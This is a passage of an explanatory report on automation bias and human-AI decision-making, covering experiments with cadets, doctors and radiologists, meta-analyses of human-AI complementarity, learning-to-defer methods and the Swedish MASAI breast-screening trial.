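Kahn and colleagues measured both tendencies in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 civilians from nine countries, who were also young and had attended university. Each participant saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each one as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then got advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

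On the easier images, where everyone could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the rounds with AI advice, and members of the public did so in 9.0 percent. Both figures are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right, where this error was impossible. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

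The researchers suggest that military training and experience with AI made the cadets more careful. That is plausible, and the cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser supposedly was. But participants with more knowledge and experience of AI were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice once the researchers adjusted for other differences. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice images right, while the public got 52 percent, about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap between the two groups in following wrong advice remained after an adjustment that included practice scores, but five practice images are a rough measure of skill.

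The results on algorithm aversion are harder to believe. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of the rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. But they counted it as rejection whenever the advice was correct and the participant did not switch. The totals suggest that this includes people who had already given the right answer, in which case much of the reported aversion is agreement with the AI. With 702 people, five easy images each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, one would expect about 1,560 easy-image rounds with advice, and the analysis covers 1,592.

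The doctors reading knee scans showed very little aversion to the AI's advice. When they had been wrong without the AI and the AI was right, they still gave a wrong answer only about 3 percent of the time.

### Doctors with a chatbot

Large language models present advice as fluent explanations, which may make errors more persuasive than they would be in a bare score. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial of how doctors handle such advice. They published the results as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

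Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual references. One group got unaltered recommendations, while the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, roughly 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

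Physicians in the group with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent in the other group. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent.

These averages understate the effect of wrong recommendations, because the flawed group received good advice in half of its cases. If the two groups did equally well on those three cases, the whole 14.4-point gap comes from the other three, where it would be nearly 29 points. The effect would be larger still among physicians who actually read the wrong advice.

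ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but its age matters less because the researchers planted the errors. A better model would make fewer mistakes, and doctors might then be less prepared for the rare ones that remain. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach with 72 physicians and a newer model to test whether on-screen warnings would help. The warnings helped somewhat.

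### Does expertise protect people?

The physicians were still influenced by wrong advice after 20 hours of training in AI. Expertise in the subject itself seemed to help in the mammography experiment, where very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than beginners. Even so, they correctly rated fewer than half of the images shown with wrong suggestions.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulging blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, with and without commercial AI software. In half of the cases, the software had marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3 percent of these cases as unremarkable without the software, but only 23.3 percent with it. The false marks did not sway the very experienced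 readers in the same way, which is reassuring, but that result depends on a handful of people.

In the knee scan study, wrong AI diagnoses misled each sports medicine expert 1.6 times on average and each general orthopaedic clinician 4.5 times. But the AI also corrected far more of the general clinicians' mistakes, about 36 each, compared with about four for each expert. Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that more experienced pathologists relied less on AI.

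These results suggest that expertise reduces automation bias but does not reliably eliminate it. Expertise probably helps more when the expert can settle the question by looking again. For example, a false mark on a blood vessel may be easier to dismiss than a wrong rating on a scale where neighbouring categories look alike.

People are also poor judges of how susceptible they are to wrong advice. Before the knee-scan test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and told them not to rely on the system when its stated confidence was low. Much of the harm from wrong diagnoses still occurred when the stated confidence was only 25 percent. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them. A deployer will therefore learn almost nothing by asking its reviewers whether they form their own view, even though they will answer sincerely.

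### Does time pressure make it worse?

The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers defer more to a machine when they have less time. Rosbach and colleagues gave pathologists a time limit for half of the images. The pathologists did not abandon correct estimates more often under the limit, but when they did, their final answers were further from the truth. The AI's number also had more influence on their estimates overall when time was limited.

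Earlier experiments found conflicting effects of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which it made people depend more on automation and a 2022 study in which it made them depend less. One possible reason for the decrease is that reading and understanding advice also takes time, so a person in a hurry may ignore it when their first impression is quicker.

In the raw data from Beck and colleagues' emissions task, the time participants spent had almost no correlation with their accuracy. After adjustment for other factors, slower participants caught more errors but also objected to more correct numbers.

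### What laboratory tasks leave out

Most of these experiments contained far more errors than a useful product would. Twelve of the last 40 mammogram suggestions were wrong, as were half of the recommendations shown to the group given flawed advice in the ChatGPT trial. Researchers need frequent errors to measure their effect in a short experiment. But if rare errors are harder to catch, people may do worse at work than in these tests.

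Other features of laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies reporting automation bias used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. Studies of experts on tasks close to their own jobs found weaker effects or none. Lack of motivation can't fully explain the problem, since the radiologists and physicians in the newer experiments were experts too. In the emissions task, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no real difference, although it was only 75 pence.

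Real reviewers face consequences that are hard to reproduce in experiments. A doctor may fear a lawsuit, and an employee may fear having to explain an override to a manager. Reviewers also use the same system for months, and they can often ask a colleague or phone the person concerned. These conditions could raise or lower the error rate.

There is less evidence from ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary drugs. Researchers could count those mistakes because a specialist can reread an electrocardiogram later. Most rejected job applications, like refused loans, have no such check.

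## How well people and AI perform together

The software made clinicians more accurate overall at reading knee scans, although it misled them in some cases. To tell whether the clinicians also improved on the software, we would need to compare the accuracy of the two together with that of the software alone.

### Augmentation and complementarity

Augmentation means that a human and an AI together do better than the human alone. Complementarity, which some researchers call synergy, means that they do better together than either does alone. If *H*, *A* and *T* are the accuracies of the human, the AI and the two together, augmentation requires *T* > *H*, and complementarity requires *T* > max(*H*, *A*).

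If a hospital must have a doctor sign every diagnosis, it can justify buying AI with augmentation alone, meaning that doctors perform better with the AI than without it. A lawmaker deciding whether to require that signature needs to know whether the doctor and the AI together perform better than the AI alone. If the AI is more accurate than the doctor, this happens only when there is complementarity, meaning that the two together outperform either one alone.

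In an invented example, a human and an AI each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Human wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The person and the AI disagree on 22 questions, and on each of those exactly one of them is right. If they keep every answer they agree on, they get 74 right, plus however many disagreements they settle correctly. They can get at most 96 right, because nothing alerts them to the four questions they both got wrong.

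The pair has to settle more than 6 of the 22 disagreements correctly to beat the human, and more than 16, or about 73 percent, to beat the AI. Tossing a coin for each disagreement takes no skill and would give an average score of 85, which is augmentation without complementarity.

The same condition can be stated in terms of overrides. The pair starts with the AI's 90 correct answers, gains one for each correct override and loses one for each wrong one. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove the general case. If the AI is the more accurate partner and the pair keeps any answer both partners gave, there is complementarity exactly when more overrides are right than wrong.

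### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, humans working with AI did better than humans alone (augmentation, *g* = 0.64) but worse than either humans alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23), so they did not achieve complementarity.

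The measure *g* is the difference between two average scores, divided by their standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.64 is a gain of 6.4 points and a *g* of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points. Researchers can use *g* to combine experiments that measured different things, such as error rates and quality ratings, but it can't be converted directly into a number of wrong decisions.

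The result reversed depending on which partner was stronger. When the human was more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Two of the experiments, with the same interface and the same AI accuracy, illustrate this:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
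| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Another likely reason is that the human made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems. When people mostly stick to their own answers, the combined score starts close to what they would score alone, which is well below the better partner's score only when the AI is better.

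The type of task mattered too. Combining people and AI reduced performance when people had to choose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), as a reviewer does when approving or refusing a loan. It seemed to improve performance when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, but that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

In October 2026, the same researchers published a successor that covers only generative AI, such as chatbots, and draws almost entirely on new studies (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, from 1,955 results). Only 171 of those results also included the AI's score alone, and in those, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). The fall from −0.23 in the earlier review to −0.35 is weak evidence that the problem has grown, because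 the margins of error overlap and removing outliers brings the new figure to −0.20.

AI agents did most of the work for the new analysis. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol screened 15,495 records, and GPT-6 Astra read the papers that passed and extracted figures from 420 of them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 then rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90 percent of the screening decisions and 83 percent of the decisions to include a paper, and found no errors in the extracted means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers also checked 30 papers per stage themselves. Finding no errors in a sample of only 30 papers is still compatible with errors in nearly a tenth of all papers.

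The experiments differ widely, which is a bigger problem for anyone applying the averages. By the usual statistical estimate, more than 90 percent of the variation in the results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. An average of −0.35 is therefore a poor guide to what will happen in any particular office or hospital. Part of the variation may come from how the work was organised. Combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation.

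The new analysis also excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids. It would have left out the points table behind Svea Ekonomi's refusal, so the 2024 figures are probably a better guide to that kind of scoring.

### Radiologists and the same X-ray twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, investigated why people fail to benefit from an accurate AI. They had 227 professional radiologists assess past patients' chest X-rays with four sets of information: the image alone, the image and the AI's predictions, the image and the patient's clinical history, or all three. The AI had seen only the image. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored everyone against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

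The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18 percent but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Seeing the clinical history did significantly improve their accuracy, reducing their average error by 4 percent.

The average effect of the AI predictions combined gains in some cases with losses in others. The predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure themselves, but reduced the accuracy of those who were confident that a condition was absent.

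Extra information can't hurt someone who uses it correctly, so the radiologists must have been combining the evidence badly. Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, even though the predictions were based on the same image they were reading themselves.

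A hypothetical example shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose the odds of a disease are even before anyone looks at the X-ray, and a faint shadow raises a radiologist's estimate to 2 to 1. The AI responds to the same shadow and also arrives at 2 to 1. If the radiologist treats the AI's result as separate evidence, she will calculate odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. But if the AI relied only on the shadow, its result adds no evidence, and the odds should stay at 2 to 1, or 67 percent.

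In the researchers' model, a radiologist who gives the AI too little weight only loses some of its benefit, but one who double counts can become less accurate than without the AI. They conclude that most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, unless training can correct these mistakes.

The AI scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers estimate that an ideal combination of both sources would have scored only modestly higher, at 0.88.

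### Doctors with language models

In the best-known trial of doctors using a language model, access to the model made almost no difference to their scores, according to the figures in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases. The median score was 76 percent for those with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The confidence interval for the effect of access ran from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

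The researchers suggested that the doctors wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions, but they didn't test these explanations. They also cautioned in UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors' Diagnoses?* that the chatbot would probably do less well in real care. A written case already contains facts that a doctor would otherwise have to get from the patient.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on this with a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration. The clinician and the AI were each supposed to assess the case independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 clinicians averaged 85 percent if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 percent if they saw it second, compared with 75 percent without AI. Neither approach beat the AI alone, which scored 87 percent in the detailed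 results and 90 percent in the abstract.

The better design therefore clearly augmented clinicians' performance, though perhaps by less than the figures suggest. The same clinicians scored 75 percent on their first answers and 82 percent later, and some might have improved simply by taking a second look. The AI's opinion was also less independent than intended. Judging by the transcripts, when clinicians answered first, their answers seem to have influenced GPT-4's analysis, even though it had been instructed to assess the case before considering them.

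Other results are mixed. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with physicians in radiology, found that the format of the advice had a large effect. A standard answer raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses by 2.5, but either gain could have been due to chance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies of clinicians working with language models. Two of them gave comparable diagnostic scores, with an average gain of about 5 points. Clinicians working with the AI did not always do better than the AI alone.

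AI may not help members of the public do better than they would alone. In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a doctor who worked on one study describes giving people short accounts of common medical problems. Those who used a chatbot identified the condition less often than those who used their usual sources. When the chatbots were given the same accounts directly, they identified relevant conditions in the vast majority of cases. People had left out important details or overlooked the right diagnosis when the chatbot mentioned it.

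### An inventory game that people improved

People and AI can perform better together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants played a game in which they ordered stock for a shop. Ordering too little meant losing sales, while ordering too much meant paying for storage. A conventional algorithm recommended a quantity, a language model revised it and gave reasons, and the participant made the final decision. These teams averaged 0.534 on a standardised profit scale, about 10 percent more than the 0.484 for the better of the two partners alone.

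The participants helped mainly where the recommendation relied on outdated information. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as in transit, and the language model did not always detect the error. Participants noticed that the orders were missing and ordered more. They also reacted to sudden changes in demand and adjusted blazer orders to the season.

Baek and colleagues found that at least 30 to 60 percent of participants, depending on the game, did better with the AI than either they or the AI would have done alone. The rise in the average score does not show this, because the average could have risen if weak players had followed the AI and strong players had ignored it. The researchers therefore compared how scores were distributed. Suppose that 70 percent of people would score below some level using the better of their own judgement and the AI's,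 but only 40 percent of people working with the AI do. At least 30 percent must then have gained from the collaboration. However, the average individual gain was clearly positive in only one of the three games.

The "human alone" in this comparison also had the conventional algorithm's advice, so the experiment measures what a language model and a person add to each other when both already have that tool. The two performed about equally well, scoring 0.482 and 0.466. That similarity helps because equally accurate partners need to settle only slightly more than half of their disagreements correctly to do better together than either does alone.

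In another version, the language model placed the orders and participants could only give it written guidance every four rounds. Those teams scored 0.464, no better than the language model alone.

### When complementarity is impossible

A pair can't improve on its better member if both make the same mistakes. In the invented example, the human was right on 80 questions and the AI on 90. In the table, those scores stay the same and only the number of questions both get wrong changes.

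| Both wrong | Disagreements | Correct settlements needed to beat the AI | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | More than 20 (67%) | 100 |
| 4 | 22 | More than 16 (73%) | 96 |
| 8 | 14 | More than 12 (86%) | 92 |
| 10 | 10 | More than 10 (impossible) | 90 |

In the last row, the human is wrong on every question that the AI gets wrong, so every override is a mistake. This overlap is plausible if a reviewer and a model learned from the same past decisions or use the same incomplete file.

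The other obstacle is that the human may not be able to tell which answer is right. In the original example, the AI is right in 16 of the 22 disagreements and the reviewer in only six, so if she overrides it in a random share of them, she does worse on average than the AI. Her confidence can help her pick out the six if she tends to be surer when she is right.

The two obstacles are connected. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied rules that combine two answers according to how confident each partner is. In their model, as errors become more correlated, a larger share of disagreements are cases where neither partner has much evidence. Beyond some point, confidence is not a reliable enough guide to which partner to follow, and no such rule can beat the better partner. Their proof does not cover discussions in which the human and the AI find an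 answer that neither had at first, or a reviewer who gets new evidence by phoning the applicant.

Campagner and colleagues tested their condition on data from seven clinical studies. Doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice, and then gave a final answer. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of overrides that were right.

| Diagnosis | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Correct overrides |
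|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rhythms | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Knee injuries | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Intestinal bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Small bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

The last three studies show complementarity. They are also the only ones in which the doctors were at least slightly better than the AI, which matches the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis. The spinal study had only seven doctors and 12 images, so its 9-point gain is the least certain.

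### What stronger AI does to human correction

In the four failures, the doctors may have become too attached to their original diagnosis because they answered first. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer 59 to 84 percent of the time. Campagner and colleagues instead describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But when the doctors were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer roughly 85 to 91 percent of the time, so they were still correcting it.

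The habit of overriding an AI does more harm when the AI is more accurate, even if people override it no more often, because there are fewer errors to correct. If the AI answers 99 of 100 questions correctly, a person can correct at most one mistake.

As AI improves, a person can therefore gain more from using it, and Vaccaro and colleagues did find more augmentation where the AI outperformed the person. But the person can also add less to what the AI does alone. The medical trials above used GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed, so doctors probably have even less to add on written cases today.

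Better models may also replace some of what people still contribute. In the inventory game, participants improved on the language model as it had improved on the algorithm, by detecting that circumstances had changed. A model that reliably detected lost orders would have left participants less to contribute.

People override a system less as they get used to it in daily work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who interpreted more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12 percent. During the rollout, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change.

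As with any low override rate, the radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. Stable mortality is mildly reassuring, but mortality is a crude measure because many missed or falsely diagnosed clots don't lead to death.

### What average accuracy leaves out

The psychologist Paul Meehl, an early advocate of statistical prediction, recognised that people should sometimes override a formula. A formula may predict that a man who goes to the cinema every week will go tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. If one case in 100 is like this, a reviewer who overrides the software only in such cases raises accuracy by at most one percentage point, but the people in those cases get correct decisions.

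Software fails in these cases partly because it lacks a relevant fact. Clinical history helped the radiologists, but the AI's predictions did not. Most laboratory tasks give the human and the AI much the same information, so they test whether people can interpret it better than the AI. They provide little evidence of how well a reviewer does when they can ask the applicant for more information, such as a payslip.

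Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy for a minority falls. Suppose that an AI alone decides correctly for 90 percent of people in every group. With a reviewer, accuracy rises to 93 percent for 900 people and falls to 80 percent for the other 100. Overall accuracy is now 91.7 percent, which counts as complementarity if the reviewer alone is less accurate than that, but the smaller group gets twice as many wrong decisions as before. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) lists this among several limits of complementarity as a standard. A person and an AI can also meet the standard with poor accuracy, as long as each is even less accurate alone.

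Ferrario and colleagues also object that the standard doesn't account for the size of the gain or the resources needed to achieve it. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient. If a reviewer at that speed raises accuracy by one percentage point, each additional correct decision takes more than four and a half hours of work. That time may be justified for a cancer diagnosis but not for a small refund. A good record also doesn't show whether to trust the human or the AI in a particular case, and it may become outdated when the software or the population changes.

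Most of these experiments have people assess every case, which is their main limitation for someone asking for a review. A reviewer who acts on request sees only contested decisions, often with new documents attached. Mistakes are probably more common among those decisions, as the Medicare appeals suggest, and the reviewer may know something that the software didn't. A person who would reduce accuracy by checking 1,000 decisions could still improve it by checking only the 20 that people contest.

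## Choosing which cases a person decides

A reviewer who checks every decision spends most of her time on ones that were already right. The alternative is deferral, where the software decides some cases and hands the rest to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the example of content moderation, where an algorithm filters out the obvious violations and human moderators review everything else.

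### Thresholds and calibration

The simplest rule uses the software's confidence, its estimate of the probability that its answer is right. The deployer picks a threshold, and the software decides the cases above it and passes the rest to a person. Research on this kind of rule goes back to 1970. If passing on a case costs a fixed fraction *c* of what an error costs, the software should decide a case only when its confidence is at least 1 − *c*. For example, if a review costs a tenth as much as an error, the threshold is 90 percent.

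This works only if the confidence figures are calibrated, meaning that when the software reports 90 percent confidence, it is right about 90 percent of the time. If it is right in only 80 percent of those cases, the deployer is accepting twice as many errors as expected. Calibration alone is not enough. Software that is right 90 percent of the time and reports 90 percent confidence in every case is calibrated, but its confidence figures can't help anyone choose which cases to send to a person.

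Language models don't always provide a usable confidence figure. A common substitute is to ask the model the same question several times and count how many answers agree. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, point out that strong agreement does not guarantee a correct answer, since a model can repeat the same mistake. The deployer therefore has to measure how often the answers are right at each level of agreement.

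The share of cases that software can decide without a person depends heavily on the mix of cases. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of AI that sorts X-rays without a radiologist, found that it handled 42 percent of them on average, with a range of 15 to nearly 100 percent between studies. The AI detected about 98 percent of the abnormal X-rays.

### Learning to defer

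A confidence threshold doesn't account for how well the reviewer would decide a case. If the software is unsure about some cases and the reviewer would do worse than the software on them, deferring them adds errors and costs money. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, in which the software learns from past human decisions which cases people handle better than it does.

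Mozannar and Sontag wrote down what such a system should minimise. With a review cost included, the average cost per case is

*L*(*h*, *r*) = E[ (1 − *r*(*x*)) · I(*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*) + *r*(*x*) · ( I(*m* ≠ *y*) + *c*(*x*) ) ].

- *x* is what the software knows about a case, and *y* is the right answer.
- *h*(*x*) is the software's answer, and *m* is the human's.
- *r*(*x*) is 1 if the case goes to the human and 0 if the software keeps it.
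- I(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, so it counts errors.
- *c*(*x*) is the cost of a review, measured in errors. If it is 0.05, twenty reviews cost as much as one mistake.
- E means the average over all cases.

The first half of the formula applies to the cases the software keeps, and the second half to those it passes to a person. The cost is lowest if the software passes on a case whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds the person's by more than the review cost.

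A count of errors is hard to minimise directly, so Mozannar and Sontag used a smoother substitute that treats "defer" as one more possible answer. Training rewards the software for the right answer and, on cases that the human got right, also for choosing "defer". With enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the best rule, but with a simpler model it may not. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes later work showing that the method can miss an error-free solution even when the model is capable of one.

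Training the software and the deferral rule together can produce a different model from training the software alone. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's examples, the cases come from two groups, and the human is always right about the larger one. A simple model trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. A model that can defer does better by specialising in the smaller group and leaving the larger one to the human. Its predictions for the larger group may then be very poor, which is a good reason not to show them to the reviewer.

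All of this requires past cases with both a human decision and a known right answer, which a lender rarely has for the people it refused.

### An example with 10,000 cases

In this invented example, the software decides 8,000 of 10,000 cases and gets 2 percent of them wrong. It passes the other 2,000 to people, who get 15 percent of them wrong. The software would have gotten 25 percent of those wrong.

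| | Software alone | Deferral | Deferral, but reviewers copy the software on half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 8,000 easier cases | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Errors in the 2,000 harder cases | 500 | 300 | 400 |
| Total | 660 | 460 | 560 |

Deferral prevents 200 errors with 2,000 reviews, or one for every ten reviews, so it is worthwhile if a review costs less than a tenth of what an error costs. The last column assumes that reviewers can see the software's answer and adopt it in 1,000 typical deferred cases. They then make 250 errors in those cases and 150 in the other 1,000. This automation bias halves the number of prevented errors to 100, or one for every 20 reviews.

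Having people decide every case could easily be worse. If they get 5 percent of the easier cases wrong, they make 700 errors in total. Deferral would then achieve complementarity, since it beats both the software and the people. But a deferral rule only selects one of two answers, so it can't do better than choosing perfectly between them in each case. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proves this limit in general form.

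### The MASAI breast-screening trial

The best evidence from practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial in which software decided how much human attention each mammogram got. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in European screening programmes, and many countries are short of radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. The 172 who declined to take part received the standard double reading. A computer randomly assigned the others to standard reading or reading with AI.

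In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored below 10, and two read each of the 7.2 percent that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were told to display the marks only at the end of their own reading. Mammograms that the software failed to analyse went to standard double reading.

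| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false alarms. Given the margin of error, the increase in cancers found could be anywhere from 9 to 51 percent. Most of the additional cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes.

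Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more is not necessarily good. The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI group no worse if they could rule out a 20 percent increase. The margin of error ran from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more, so the result met that standard.

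The result does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". There were 11 fewer with AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 percent with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8 percent without (262 of 355), a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were not recalled, was 98.5 percent in both groups. But detecting cancers that would never have caused harm also raises sensitivity, and *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

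MASAI is also weaker evidence for leaving people out than it might seem, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The software decided only which ones got a second reader. The trial also can't separate the effect of this allocation from that of showing radiologists the software's scores and marks. Hernström and colleagues showed the scores in the hope that radiologists would look harder at high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. This is a good use of anchoring, and the radiologists did not simply follow the scores. They were told to recall every woman in the software's highest-risk category except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 39 percent.

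According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in screening. England is testing it first in a trial called EDITH. The health service began inviting women in November 2026 and expects the trial to include nearly 700,000 over three years, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The trial will test whether one specialist instead of two is enough for most images. A specialist will still see every scan.

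### Confident errors and changing caseloads

In the 10,000-case example, deferral leaves 160 errors in the cases the software decides. Better reviewers can't reduce that number, because they never see those cases.

The errors may also be concentrated among a few people. Suppose that 200 of the 8,000 kept cases concern people with unusual records, and the software is wrong about 40 percent of them. Those 80 errors would be half the total, but the overall error rate for kept cases would still be 2 percent. Software can be particularly confident when it works from a wrong record. The hospital patient whose file contained her dog's prescriptions may have looked like a clear case.

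A threshold that was right last year can also become wrong when the caseload changes. If a recession brings a lender applicants unlike those in its old data, the error rate in kept cases might rise from 2 to 5 percent, causing 400 errors instead of 160. Reviewers might not notice, because the deferred cases could look much the same as before. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis model whose poor performance had not shown up in routine hospital use. It scored only 0.63 in an outside test, where guessing would score 0.5.

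### Hard cases and long queues

Deferral also changes the reviewer's job, since she now gets only the difficult cases. In the example, she is wrong on 300 of the 2,000 deferred cases, or 15 percent, compared with 5 percent of ordinary cases. A manager who knows only her error rate on ordinary cases might expect 100 errors.

Human reviewers also get tired. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, object that deferral methods treat human accuracy as constant. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is typical. Their method tracks how many cases the reviewer has handled and sends fewer when fatigue is likely to cause mistakes. It did better than earlier methods on several sets of images, but the reviewers were simulated. In one simulation, accuracy started at 90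 percent, rose to 100 as the reviewer warmed up, and then fell towards 70. Real reviewers may tire more slowly or recover after a break.

The number of cases the software can defer also depends on staff. If it defers 2,000 cases a month and reviewers can handle 1,500, the backlog grows by 500 a month. After six months, a new case waits two months. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that much of the earlier research either ignored limits on capacity or learned each decision-maker's strengths in advance.

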